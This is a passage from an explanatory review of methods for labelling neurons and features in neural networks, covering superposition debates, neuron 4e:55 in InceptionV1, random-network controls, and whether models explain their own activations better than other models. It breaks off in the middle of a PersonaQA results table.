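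Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they show what a language model can do with a direction, not how it normally stores concepts. Still, a label such as "days of the week" gives a direction one meaning at every strength, and any such label would be wrong for Hewitt's vector at three strengths out of four.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Superposition is the assumption that has mattered most for labelling. It is the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated things, if those things don't interfere with one another. This is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that seem unrelated. As Cammarata points out, if the hypothesis is right, the things that share a neuron reveal almost nothing about that neuron, and researchers must untangle the network before they can study it. Anthropic (2022) had reported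 that neurons with a clear meaning seemed rare in large language models, and SAEs became the main tool for untangling networks.

However, a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways one can arise. The simplest needs only two neurons and two concepts. If the target represents one concept as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1), the first neuron is active for both, even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

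The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to the introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons*, researchers looked for a property the two share and considered "sleekness". A neuron that detected sleekness should also have responded to snakes and ferrets, but they found that it responded only to cats and cars. This is good evidence against sleekness, but weaker evidence against any other property that a cat's face and a car might share.

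Cammarata helped make this neuron famous as a co-author of *Zoom In*, but in October 2026 he withdrew the interpretation. Gao (高, 2026) describes the new evidence in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation.

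He blames the old interpretation on the tools. Researchers used to find out what a neuron detects by having a program synthesise the image that activated it most. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so the program could raise the activation by adding whiskers and fur, and researchers saw an animal. Cammarata's group constrained the program to follow how real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it.

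This is better than relabelling the same pictures, because the V shape predicts responses to things that are neither cats nor cars and accounts for the images that suppress the neuron. But "V shape" is a loose description, and someone who already believes the hypothesis can find a V in many photographs. The evidence would be more convincing if people who didn't know the hypothesis had sorted new images by shape before anyone measured the activations.

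Cammarata also revisits the one circuit that *Zoom In* offered as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. *Zoom In* interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Gao, agents traced the circuit, switched off parts of it, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Many photographs of dogs fit that description, as do some photographs of cars.

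To test superposition, Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features into each one, the 10 neurons should have been hard to interpret. Instead, each was interpretable and responded to a broader range of related features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten narrower curve detectors. The same result in a late layer would be stronger evidence. Early layers of an image model mostly detect simple shapes, which are related to each other, so their neurons have fewer unrelated features to combine.

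Cammarata reports a different result for the late layers. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he counts 99 to 100 percent as easy.

### Do language models have clean neurons too?

Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. In a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata found that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In the 2023 OpenAI project that introduced automated labels, which Cammarata started, only about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

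He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An explainer that saw only the first and last would report two unrelated meanings.

Some of the apparent mixtures come from the explainer's limited evidence. Cammarata's tool gave a Titanic neuron several "unrelated jobs" because it used only the preceding text as context, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. He also cautions that the 90 percent depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one thing, since a broad enough definition would make any neuron clean.

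Work by other groups partly supports him. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than saying each neuron has a single role, since a neuron can contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in the next.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. The neuron's activation predicts when such a feature is active with a median AUC of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For these features, it hardly matters whether the explainer is given the neuron or the learned feature, because it would see nearly the same texts either way.

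Researchers have also objected. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises reactions that *MIT Technology Review* gathered. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Hilton's estimate could be right even if neurons are clean, because a person could read every neuron and still not know how the model works.

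More specific evidence against Cammarata comes from InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the model's early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set known from single neurons. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. By contrast, Gao reports that Cammarata measured SAE features responding several times more broadly than the original neurons. Both findings could hold for different features, but they are not easy to reconcile.

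Even perfect neuron labels would leave a great deal to read, because a full explanation would need so many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took a rule that Tigges and colleagues had applied to one model and applied it to 23 open models. The rule keeps only the strongest neurons on each token and allows the loss to rise by 2.9 percent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results do not test whether the labels are right.

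The same study gives an example of architecture affecting how neurons should be labeled. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. Those neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sends them. In two such models, the researchers sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. An explainer that didn't know about the router would attribute the effect of the router's sorting to the neuron. The researchers have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

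Perhaps neither assumption should apply everywhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but not among MLP neurons, because superposition in both would create too much interference. If that is right, an explainer should look for a single theme in a neuron but be more suspicious of one in a single slot of the residual stream.

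### Telling the explainer to expect several meanings

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) build the opposite expectation into the explainer. They start from the view that many neurons are polysemantic and that a single label for such a neuron becomes a vague generalization.

The system uses several agents. One reads the texts that most activate a neuron and writes a broad explanation that keeps every plausible cue. Another splits this explanation into separate conditions, and a clustering step groups similar ones. One neuron might end up with two groups, one for causes and one for uses of a preposition. The last agent refines a label for each group, using its earlier labels and their scores. The scores level off after about five rounds.

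The system found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rounds of improvement raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average score rose from 0.517 to 0.619.

These gains show that feedback from real activations improves a label, but not that the neurons have several meanings. The main comparison was between the full system and the same system without its last agent, and both versions used the same groups. The improvement loop can't merge two groups that belong together. An agent that keeps every plausible cue would probably find several meanings in a neuron with only one.

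A similar system for images could go wrong on the neuron for cats and cars. It would presumably form one group for cat faces and another for car fronts. The labels could predict the activations within each group well, and further rounds might add whiskers to one and headlights to the other, but nothing would prompt the system to try a jet of water. An explainer that assumes one meaning would fail on a different kind of neuron, one that responds to two things that really are unrelated, because it would either leave one out or invent a theme to cover both.

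The disagreement between NeuronScope's counts and Cammarata's 90 percent is hard to interpret because the two studies used different models and also gave their explainers different ideas of what to look for. A fairer test would have one explainer write both kinds of account for the same neuron, then try inputs on which the accounts disagree.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

All of these explainers assume there is at least one meaning to find. An untrained network is a useful check on this assumption. It has the same architecture as a trained one, but its weights are random, so it has learned no concepts for an explainer to name.

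In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia, a family of open language models, and on those of randomised versions of the same models. They labelled and scored both sets of features with the same automated methods. The scores were similar in many settings.

A plausible reason that an explainer can score well on a random network is that the network still receives real text and still turns different tokens into different activations. An SAE can find a feature that activates on "Monday", and the explainer can label it "the word Monday". The label would be correct and would earn a high score, but the structure it describes was already in the text before the network processed it.

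So the explainer in this control isn't necessarily hallucinating. Its label can correctly describe when the feature activates and still mislead readers, who will take it as evidence of something the target learned. An explainer that knew the target was untrained could say so, or at least restrict itself to labels about particular tokens. An explainer that has to infer this from activating texts has little evidence, and being prompted to say what a feature is looking for gives it no reason to answer "nothing".

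The control also changes how to interpret a high score. If labels for a trained model average 0.80 and labels for a randomised version of it average 0.76, training accounts for at most a small part of the 0.80. Heap and colleagues recommend using randomised baselines routinely, along with measures of how abstract a feature is, since a feature for a single token is much easier to get from a random network than a feature for sarcasm. Tests of a feature's effect on the output, like the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, should also help, because an untrained network has no sensible output for the feature to influence.

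*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later randomised parts of the SAE instead of the target. It compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns stayed random. These were nearly as interpretable as the fully trained SAEs. A readable label is therefore weak evidence for assumptions about what the target has learned or which directions it uses.

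### Labelling a model of proteins

An explainer has even less information when it cannot interpret the target's inputs. ESM-2, a language model for proteins, reads a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A general-purpose explainer can identify what "Tuesday" and "Friday" have in common, but it would struggle to do the same for two stretches of amino acids.

*InterPLM* (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2 and compared their features with biologists' annotations in protein databases, such as where a protein binds to another molecule. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known concepts, covering up to 143 concepts in total. At most 46 individual neurons matched, covering at most 15 concepts. *InterPLM* takes this to suggest that protein models store most concepts in superposition. This is the most direct evidence here against studying neurons alone, though an SAE has more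 chances to match because it has many more features than the layer has neurons. Cammarata might also reply that a neuron with a broad function would match no single annotation well.

InterPLM then used a language model to label the features, with the annotations as background. Because the annotations describe what the proteins do, the language model could propose a biological function where the letters alone might have supported only a list of common amino acids. This is probably the clearest benefit of domain knowledge for any explainer in this section, but the comparison between features and neurons doesn't measure it. Measuring it would require the same language model to label the same features with and without the annotations.

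The annotations also have gaps, and some of ESM-2's features formed coherent groups that matched no annotation. An explainer that treated the database as a complete list of possible answers would have forced these features into the nearest category or dismissed them as noise. InterPLM instead treats some mismatches as gaps in the database. If a feature tracks a known kind of site but activates on a protein without that annotation, the annotation may be missing. A laboratory experiment on the protein could show whether the site is there, without relying on the database or the explainer.

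## Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

An explainer built from a different model has only the evidence it receives about its target and whatever its training data contained about similar models. A copy of the target also has the target's weights, so its layers can already process the target's activations, and it tends to give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

Researchers expect models to have privileged access. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as access to internal variables that nobody could reliably recover by studying the model's behaviour. If models have it, the best explainer for a model may be a copy of that model, even when much stronger models are available.

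### Training a copy to explain the original

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) hypothesized that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. To test this, they fine-tuned an explainer to describe a target model, which they left unchanged. The explainer was either a copy of the target or a different model, so "self-explanation" here means that a fine-tuned copy explains the original.

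Each training example pairs a question q about the target M with a reference answer T(M, q), which comes from an existing interpretability method. Training minimises

L = −E[log p(T(M, q) | q)],

where p is the probability the explainer gives to the reference answer and E is the average over questions. The explainer learns to reproduce what the method would have reported. Some questions ask what activates a feature, others ask what activation patching would do to the output, and the rest ask what would happen if part of the prompt were missing.

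For features, the reference answers were Neuronpedia labels, which another language model had written from texts that activate each feature. Li and colleagues gave the explainer none of these texts. They asked it what a certain word means at a certain layer, and put the feature's vector v where that word's embedding would go.

This requires a vector of the right length. Llama-3.1-8B, the target, uses 4,096 numbers per token, while Llama-3.1-70B uses 8,192. To use the larger model as an explainer, Li and colleagues multiplied v by a matrix Π with 8,192 rows and 4,096 columns. They trained Π together with the explainer, using a separate matrix for each layer of the target.

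The matrix also has to convert directions. For example, if vectors had only two numbers, the target might represent cities along (1, 0) and verbs along (0, 1), while the explainer did the reverse. Without conversion, the explainer would label the target's city feature as "verbs". A matrix that swaps the two numbers would fix this. Directions can differ even when widths are equal, and Li and colleagues list Qwen3-8B among the explainers that needed a projection, although its activations are as wide as the target's.

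The 70B explainer was trained with two versions of Π. One started from random numbers, and the other started out aligned because it had first been trained to turn the target's activations on ordinary web text into the explainer's activations on the same text.

### A close relative does as well as the target

Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 features held out of training. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each new label with the one on Neuronpedia. The researchers also tested the explainers on full activations, a kind of vector that was not in the training data. Full activations had no reference labels, so the researchers used the simulator score for them.

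The table gives both scores out of 100. The last column shows how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. It is the average correlation, also out of 100, between the activation patterns of the target's SAE features in the two models.

| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Judge, held-out features | Simulator, full activations | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 100 |
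| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | not reported |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five | 40.1 | 43.3 | |

The target's copy clearly beats Qwen3-8B and the 70B model, especially on full activations. On those, even the untrained copy and a simple lookup that repeats the label of the most similar training feature score higher than either model. The untrained copy, however, had five attempts at each vector and kept the best. Qwen3-8B seems to have learned to convert only the kind of vector it was trained on.

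But Llama-3-8B explains the target as well as the target explains itself, so the advantage isn't unique to the target. The two models have the same architecture, nearly the same training and almost the same activations.

A second experiment, with Gemma-2-9B as the target, makes this clearer. The target's copy scored 43.5 with the judge and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, as the hypothesis predicts, but the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B scored highest, at 57.1. Li and colleagues think the abilities it gained from instruction tuning mattered more than the slight difference between its activations and the target's.

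The judge's scores depend on Neuronpedia's labels, which can be wrong. A person reviewed 100 answers that the judge had scored 0 and attributed about 27 percent to mistakes by the explainer and 43.5 percent to poor reference labels. For example, one feature activates on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labels it as concerning computational processes, while the trained explainer wrote that it marks comparisons and contrasts. Such errors probably lower the scores of all the explainers, so they affect the absolute scores more than the ranking.

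The copy also learned from far fewer examples. With 1,024 training features per layer, or 0.8 percent of the total, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 percent of its final judge score and 89 percent of its final score on full activations. Qwen3-8B reached 35 and 46 percent. Their judge scores at that point were roughly 54 and 25. Labels are expensive to produce, so this may be the most useful result for anyone who wants to label a new model.

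### How much of the advantage is alignment?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the advantage follows from how the comparison works. A model always computes in its own representational space, while an outside explainer must first learn to convert the target's vectors into its own space. They don't dispute that the copy scores higher, but they object to treating this as evidence that the copy introspects, meaning that it has a separate capacity to inspect its own states.

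The two versions of the 70B explainer are a good test of this objection. They share the same model and training examples and differ only in how well the projection was aligned at the start. On held-out features, the version with a random initial projection trailed the target's copy by 12.3 points, as measured by the judge, and alignment closed 10.2 points of that gap. On full activations, it trailed by 37.1 points and alignment closed 21.2.

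So alignment accounts for at least 83 percent of the first gap and 57 percent of the second. Its real share may be larger, because the aligned projection was still a rough conversion, with a similarity of only 54 in the table above. The 70B model also differed in being fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. This probably isn't why it did worse, since the 8B copy scored about the same with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

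The patching experiment is harder to explain by alignment alone. Li and colleagues gave the target, now Qwen3-8B, a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with a list of possible answers. They also ran the target on "Rome is the capital of" and copied one token's activations, across a quarter of the layers, from that run into the first. The explainer received the first prompt, the location of the pasted activations, and their average. It had to predict whether the target's answer would change and what it would be.

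A Qwen3-8B explainer got both parts right in 64.0 percent of cases, compared with 54.1 percent for a Llama-3.1-8B explainer. Without training for the task, Qwen3-8B got both parts right in 5.0 percent of cases, so a model can't simply report the effects of patching when asked.

Li and colleagues then trained the Qwen explainer without the pasted activation. It still scored 59.9, 5.8 points more than Llama scored with the activation, so more than half of Qwen's 9.9-point advantage remained. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, the explainer copied from it scored 48.6 with the activation and 45.2 without it, and Qwen scored 41.7 with it.

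An explainer can do this well without the activation partly because the answer stays the same in half the examples. In those cases, the correct prediction is the target's ordinary answer to the prompt, which a copy of the target can find by answering the prompt itself.

### When the explainer receives only text

In the third experiment, which uses no vectors, Li and colleagues added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice exam questions. The explainer received the question and the hint, and had to predict what the target would answer if the hint were removed.

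When Qwen3-8B was the target, a copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. When Llama was the target and the hint was worded differently, a copy of Llama scored 63.8 percent and Qwen scored 56.7 percent. The objection about representational space does not apply here, because the explainer reads the question through its own embeddings and has no activations from another model to convert.

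Shared behaviour is a likely source of the advantage. Singh and colleagues, discussing an earlier study, describe self-simulation, in which a model internally computes the answer it would give and then reports the property it was asked about. A copy of Qwen can answer the exam question as if the hint were not there, and if the original would choose C by mistake, the copy probably will too. Llama may know the correct answer and still mispredict Qwen's, because it makes different mistakes.

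If this explanation is right, the copy's advantage should be largest on questions where the two models give different answers without the hint, and should mostly disappear where they give the same answer.

Self-simulation counts as privileged access under the definition that Singh and colleagues use, because an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt alone. But a model can simulate itself without representing anything about its own activations, which introspection in their stronger sense requires. The model's accuracy alone can't show whether it is introspecting in that sense.

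Experiments by Singh and colleagues show how easily a model can seem to read its own activations. In one, a model used examples in its prompt to predict labels that researchers had derived from its activations. Simple classifiers could predict some of these labels just as well from the words' embeddings, before the model's layers had processed them. Other labels followed the meaning of the text, such as whether it described unethical behaviour. When the researchers used scrambled labels to choose a direction in the activations, so that the direction no longer followed that meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label.

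In a second experiment, models had to report whether a concept had been injected into their activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could often tell these trials from normal ones. But they also reported an injection when the prompt merely told them they were obsessed with the concept. They still confused the two cases when the possible answers included "the prompt was manipulated". They may have detected that something was unusual without detecting where it came from. This doesn't show that models are incapable of introspection, and Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach them to tell the two cases apart.

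Other tests of self-prediction find no advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. One version of each model was trained on claims about itself, and another on claims about the other model. Both kinds of training helped, and each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites work by Song and colleagues on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models.

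The results on changed prompts and on hints seem to conflict, since the models are nearly the same, but the difference between the tasks may explain this. Judging whether a claim about behaviour is true may depend mostly on general tendencies that any model can learn from the training data. Predicting the exact letter depends on what the target believes about one particular exam question, which another model would not learn from a few thousand examples about other questions.

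### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

The explainers above that did well all had special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied the explanations that ordinary models give for their own answers. These explanations describe a decision rather than label parts of a network, but the study includes large commercial models, so it is a useful check on results from small open ones.

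A model might receive a patient's profile, predict heart disease, and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will answer for a similar patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

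If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80 to 87 percent, they remove 7 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 35 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

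| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation | Difference, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

A model's own explanation was slightly better in every model family, but another model's explanation provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain. Capable models that reach the same answer evidently share most of what makes these explanations useful. For example, if a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's chest pain, other models would probably give the same reason.

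Part of the difference may come from written reasoning. Some of these models work through a problem in text before they answer, and may use that text when they explain themselves. Gemma 3 models don't reason this way and still had an advantage, but theirs was the smallest of the five.

The substitute explainers were also at a disadvantage because each was explaining its own decision and had not studied the target. An outside explainer that had seen a hundred of the target's other answers might well have closed a gap of two to four points. The comparison shows that reasons from a model that hasn't studied the target are slightly less useful than the target's own, but it provides little evidence about how a well-informed outside model would do.

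### Using a larger model to explain a smaller one

If most of the difficulty for an outside explainer is conversion, a good converter should let researchers train one strong explainer and use it for many targets. Two systems from 2026 are attempts at this.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe an SAE feature from its direction alone. It adds the direction to the explainer's activations at a chosen layer, whereas Li and colleagues put it in place of a word. Training only the layers after that point preserves the space in which the direction was defined.

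An adapter trained on ordinary unlabeled text connects a different target to the explainer. Both models read the same tokens, and the adapter A(x) = Wx + b learns to turn one model's activation x into the other's. A feature v is a direction added to an activation h, so the system converts the difference it makes: A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv. The constant b cancels out.

Meng and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. The table shows how often a judge model rated a new label as agreeing with Neuronpedia's. One test set has 1,000 features with labels of ordinary quality, and another has 1,000 features that passed a stricter quality filter.

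| Target | Explainer | Ordinary set | Stricter set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Its own verbalizer | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| 1B | 27B verbalizer with adapter | 18.2% | 17.4% |
| 4B | Its own verbalizer | 37.6% | 39.4% |
| 4B | 27B verbalizer with adapter | 32.8% | 32.1% |

The 27B explainer beat the 1B model's own verbalizer without training on any labels for the 1B model's features. But with 1,000 features, a difference of about three points could be due to chance, and Meng and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The 27B explainer lost by a larger and more convincing margin on the 4B model's features. A copy of the 4B model explained them better, even though the 27B explainer is almost seven times its size and had learned from twice as many labels.

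A larger explainer may help only if its extra skill outweighs what is lost in conversion. On this reading, the 1B verbalizer was so poor that a stronger explainer could make up for the loss, but the 4B verbalizer was already good enough that a stronger explainer couldn't. The scores measure agreement with Neuronpedia's labels, which came from another explainer, so a more faithful label could count as wrong.

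The second system works across model families. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes an adapter that turns an activation into several artificial words, which a shared explainer reads along with a question. In training, the adapter first learns to produce words from which the frozen explainer can reconstruct the original text. The adapter and the explainer then learn together to answer questions about that text, such as what a person's profession is or what the main topic is.

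The next table gives results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order, and BERTScore measures similarity in meaning.

| Explainer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

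Llama scores 0.012 higher on ROUGE-L than Qwen3-4B at reading Llama's activations, with a 95 percent interval of 0.002 to 0.022. When Gemma-3-4B is the target, the difference is indistinguishable from zero. The 14B Qwen model scores slightly higher than Llama at reading Llama's activations, so a stronger outside model can match the target once it has a good adapter.

A weaker explainer can also be good enough. Qwen3-4B read activations from Yi-1.5-34B, a model more than eight times its size, with a BERTScore of 0.377. For a 12B target, using a 4B explainer cut the training compute for the two stages together from 33.6 to 14.3 GPU-hours per pass through the data, and the predictions were only slightly worse.

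Llama's copy had a clearer lead on questions about specific facts, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.295 against 0.265 for Qwen3-4B, but Qwen3-4B was slightly ahead on summaries. A small error in conversion may confuse one profession with another while leaving the general topic intact.

None of these readings is very reliable. When two judge models checked Qwen3-4B's answers about its own activations, they found the details at least partly supported by the source for 24 to 30 percent of factual questions. The topic was right in 64 to 70 percent of cases. The test also concerns what someone could recover from an activation, which may differ from how the target uses it.

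### What does it mean to know the architecture?

The experiments in this section test a different kind of knowledge from facts about the target's design given in a prompt. Li and colleagues did test one such fact, the number of the layer a feature came from. Across 100 prompts, 77.3 percent of the first ten tokens in the labels stayed the same when they removed the layer number, and 75.2 percent did when they replaced it with a wrong one.

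This is close to a test of whether a false layer number anchors the explainer. The number, true or false, had little effect on the explainer's labels. But the comparison counts changes in wording, so it doesn't show whether the labels became less accurate. The result also may not hold for a one-shot explainer that reads texts, since it has no vector to rely on.

In the patching task, leaving out the layer number did not lower the score. The explainer might not need the number because it could already get that information from the activation and the surrounding text. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to identify which token and block of layers an activation came from, using only those two inputs, it was exactly right 98.7 percent of the time.

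Sharing a general design isn't enough either. Llama-3.1-70B has the same training regimen as the 8B target and, apart from size, basically the same architecture. But with a random projection, it performed worst of the trained explainers in the comparison, below Qwen3-8B, which is from another family. With a better conversion matrix, it outperformed Qwen3-8B.

The Universal Activation Verbalizer most clearly separates the skill of explaining from knowledge of the target. It trained an explainer on Llama activations, froze it, and trained only a new adapter for Qwen3-4B. This gave a BERTScore of 0.347, compared with 0.344 when both parts were trained on Qwen3-4B. Everything specific to the new target was in the adapter, which contains no statements about layers or training data.

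This kind of knowledge can still be wrong. In an ablation, the developers kept the explainer's training but removed the information from the activation. The explainer still did fairly well on questions about tone or sentiment, where it could rely on what answers usually look like, but much worse on specific facts. They also report that when the adapter is poorly aligned, the explainer can write fluent text unrelated to the input.

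## When an explainer describes activations, whose knowledge does it report?

A verbalizer is a language model with extensive knowledge of its own. Suppose someone gives it an activation that the target computed while reading "Paris" and asks which country the city is in. If it answers "France", the target may have recalled the country, and the activation may contain it. The activation might instead contain only the word "Paris", and the verbalizer might supply the country. Or the verbalizer might have guessed without reading anything from the activation. The answer is correct in all three cases, but it reports the target's knowledge only in the first.

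### Two ways to feed activations to a verbalizer

Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to separate these cases for two well-known methods.

The first is Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. It needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target.

1. Run the target on a text, such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and save the last token's activation at one layer.
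2. Give the verbalizer an unfinished sentence with a placeholder, such as "The official currency of x".
3. Replace the verbalizer's own activation at x with the saved one, and let the verbalizer finish the sentence.

Nobody knows in advance which of the verbalizer's layers should receive the activation, so the usual test tries them all. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it gives 32 answers. The test counts a success if any answer contains the right word.

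The second method is Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), from Pan and colleagues. It takes the activations of every token in the text at one layer and inserts them all into the verbalizer's first layer, and the verbalizer produces a single answer. The verbalizer must first learn to use these activations, so Pan and colleagues fine-tuned it on LatentQA, a collection of questions and answers about activations.

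### A model that reads only the text does as well

The usual benchmark for these methods consists of questions about facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

Millicent Li and colleagues added a baseline, an ordinary copy of the model that received the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT and this baseline both averaged 0.64 over six kinds of fact, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The Patchscopes scores are unstable. Its Llama average rose to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same test in a different order on their hardware.

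The averages are equal, but the results differ by question. With Llama, LIT beat the baseline on both questions about athletes, naming the right sport 84 percent of the time compared with the baseline's 76 percent, but did worse at naming the countries that foods come from.

LIT must have got some information from the activations, because it had no other way to identify the athlete or country the text was about. But the target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model, so both had learned the same facts. The benchmark can't show whether LIT extracted the athlete's sport from the activations, or extracted only the name and supplied the sport from what it had already learned.

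Using a verbalizer from another model family would help separate the two sources, but Ministral was right between 0 and 20 percent of the time when it read Llama's activations through LIT. For example, it gave Japan as the origin of a dish when the text was about paella. Millicent Li and colleagues say inadequate training may be the cause, which seems likely because the adapters in the previous section let one family read another's activations much more successfully.

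### Rebuilding the text from the activations

A verbalizer could do well on a benchmark by recovering the target's input and answering from that, a shortcut researchers call text inversion. To test how well this shortcut works, Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from the target's activations. An ordinary language model then answered the benchmark questions from the reconstruction.

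Reconstructions from the activations of every token were almost perfect, and answers based on them averaged 0.64, the same as LIT's. Reconstructions from a single activation were much less accurate. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which has the right structure but the wrong stadium. Answers based on these poor reconstructions still averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes, and did better than Patchscopes on three of the six kinds of fact.

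This shows that high scores on this benchmark require only the input and general knowledge, but it doesn't prove that LIT reconstructs the text internally.

### What the target learned about invented people

A better test needs facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Millicent Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They generated 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person and trained the target on them. This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions.

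- In the original version, the facts fit the names. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the names stay the same but the facts move between people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, everything is invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The target's input was then "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the verbalizer had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x". The table shows how often each method gave the right country, with Llama as both target and verbalizer.

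| What the target had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
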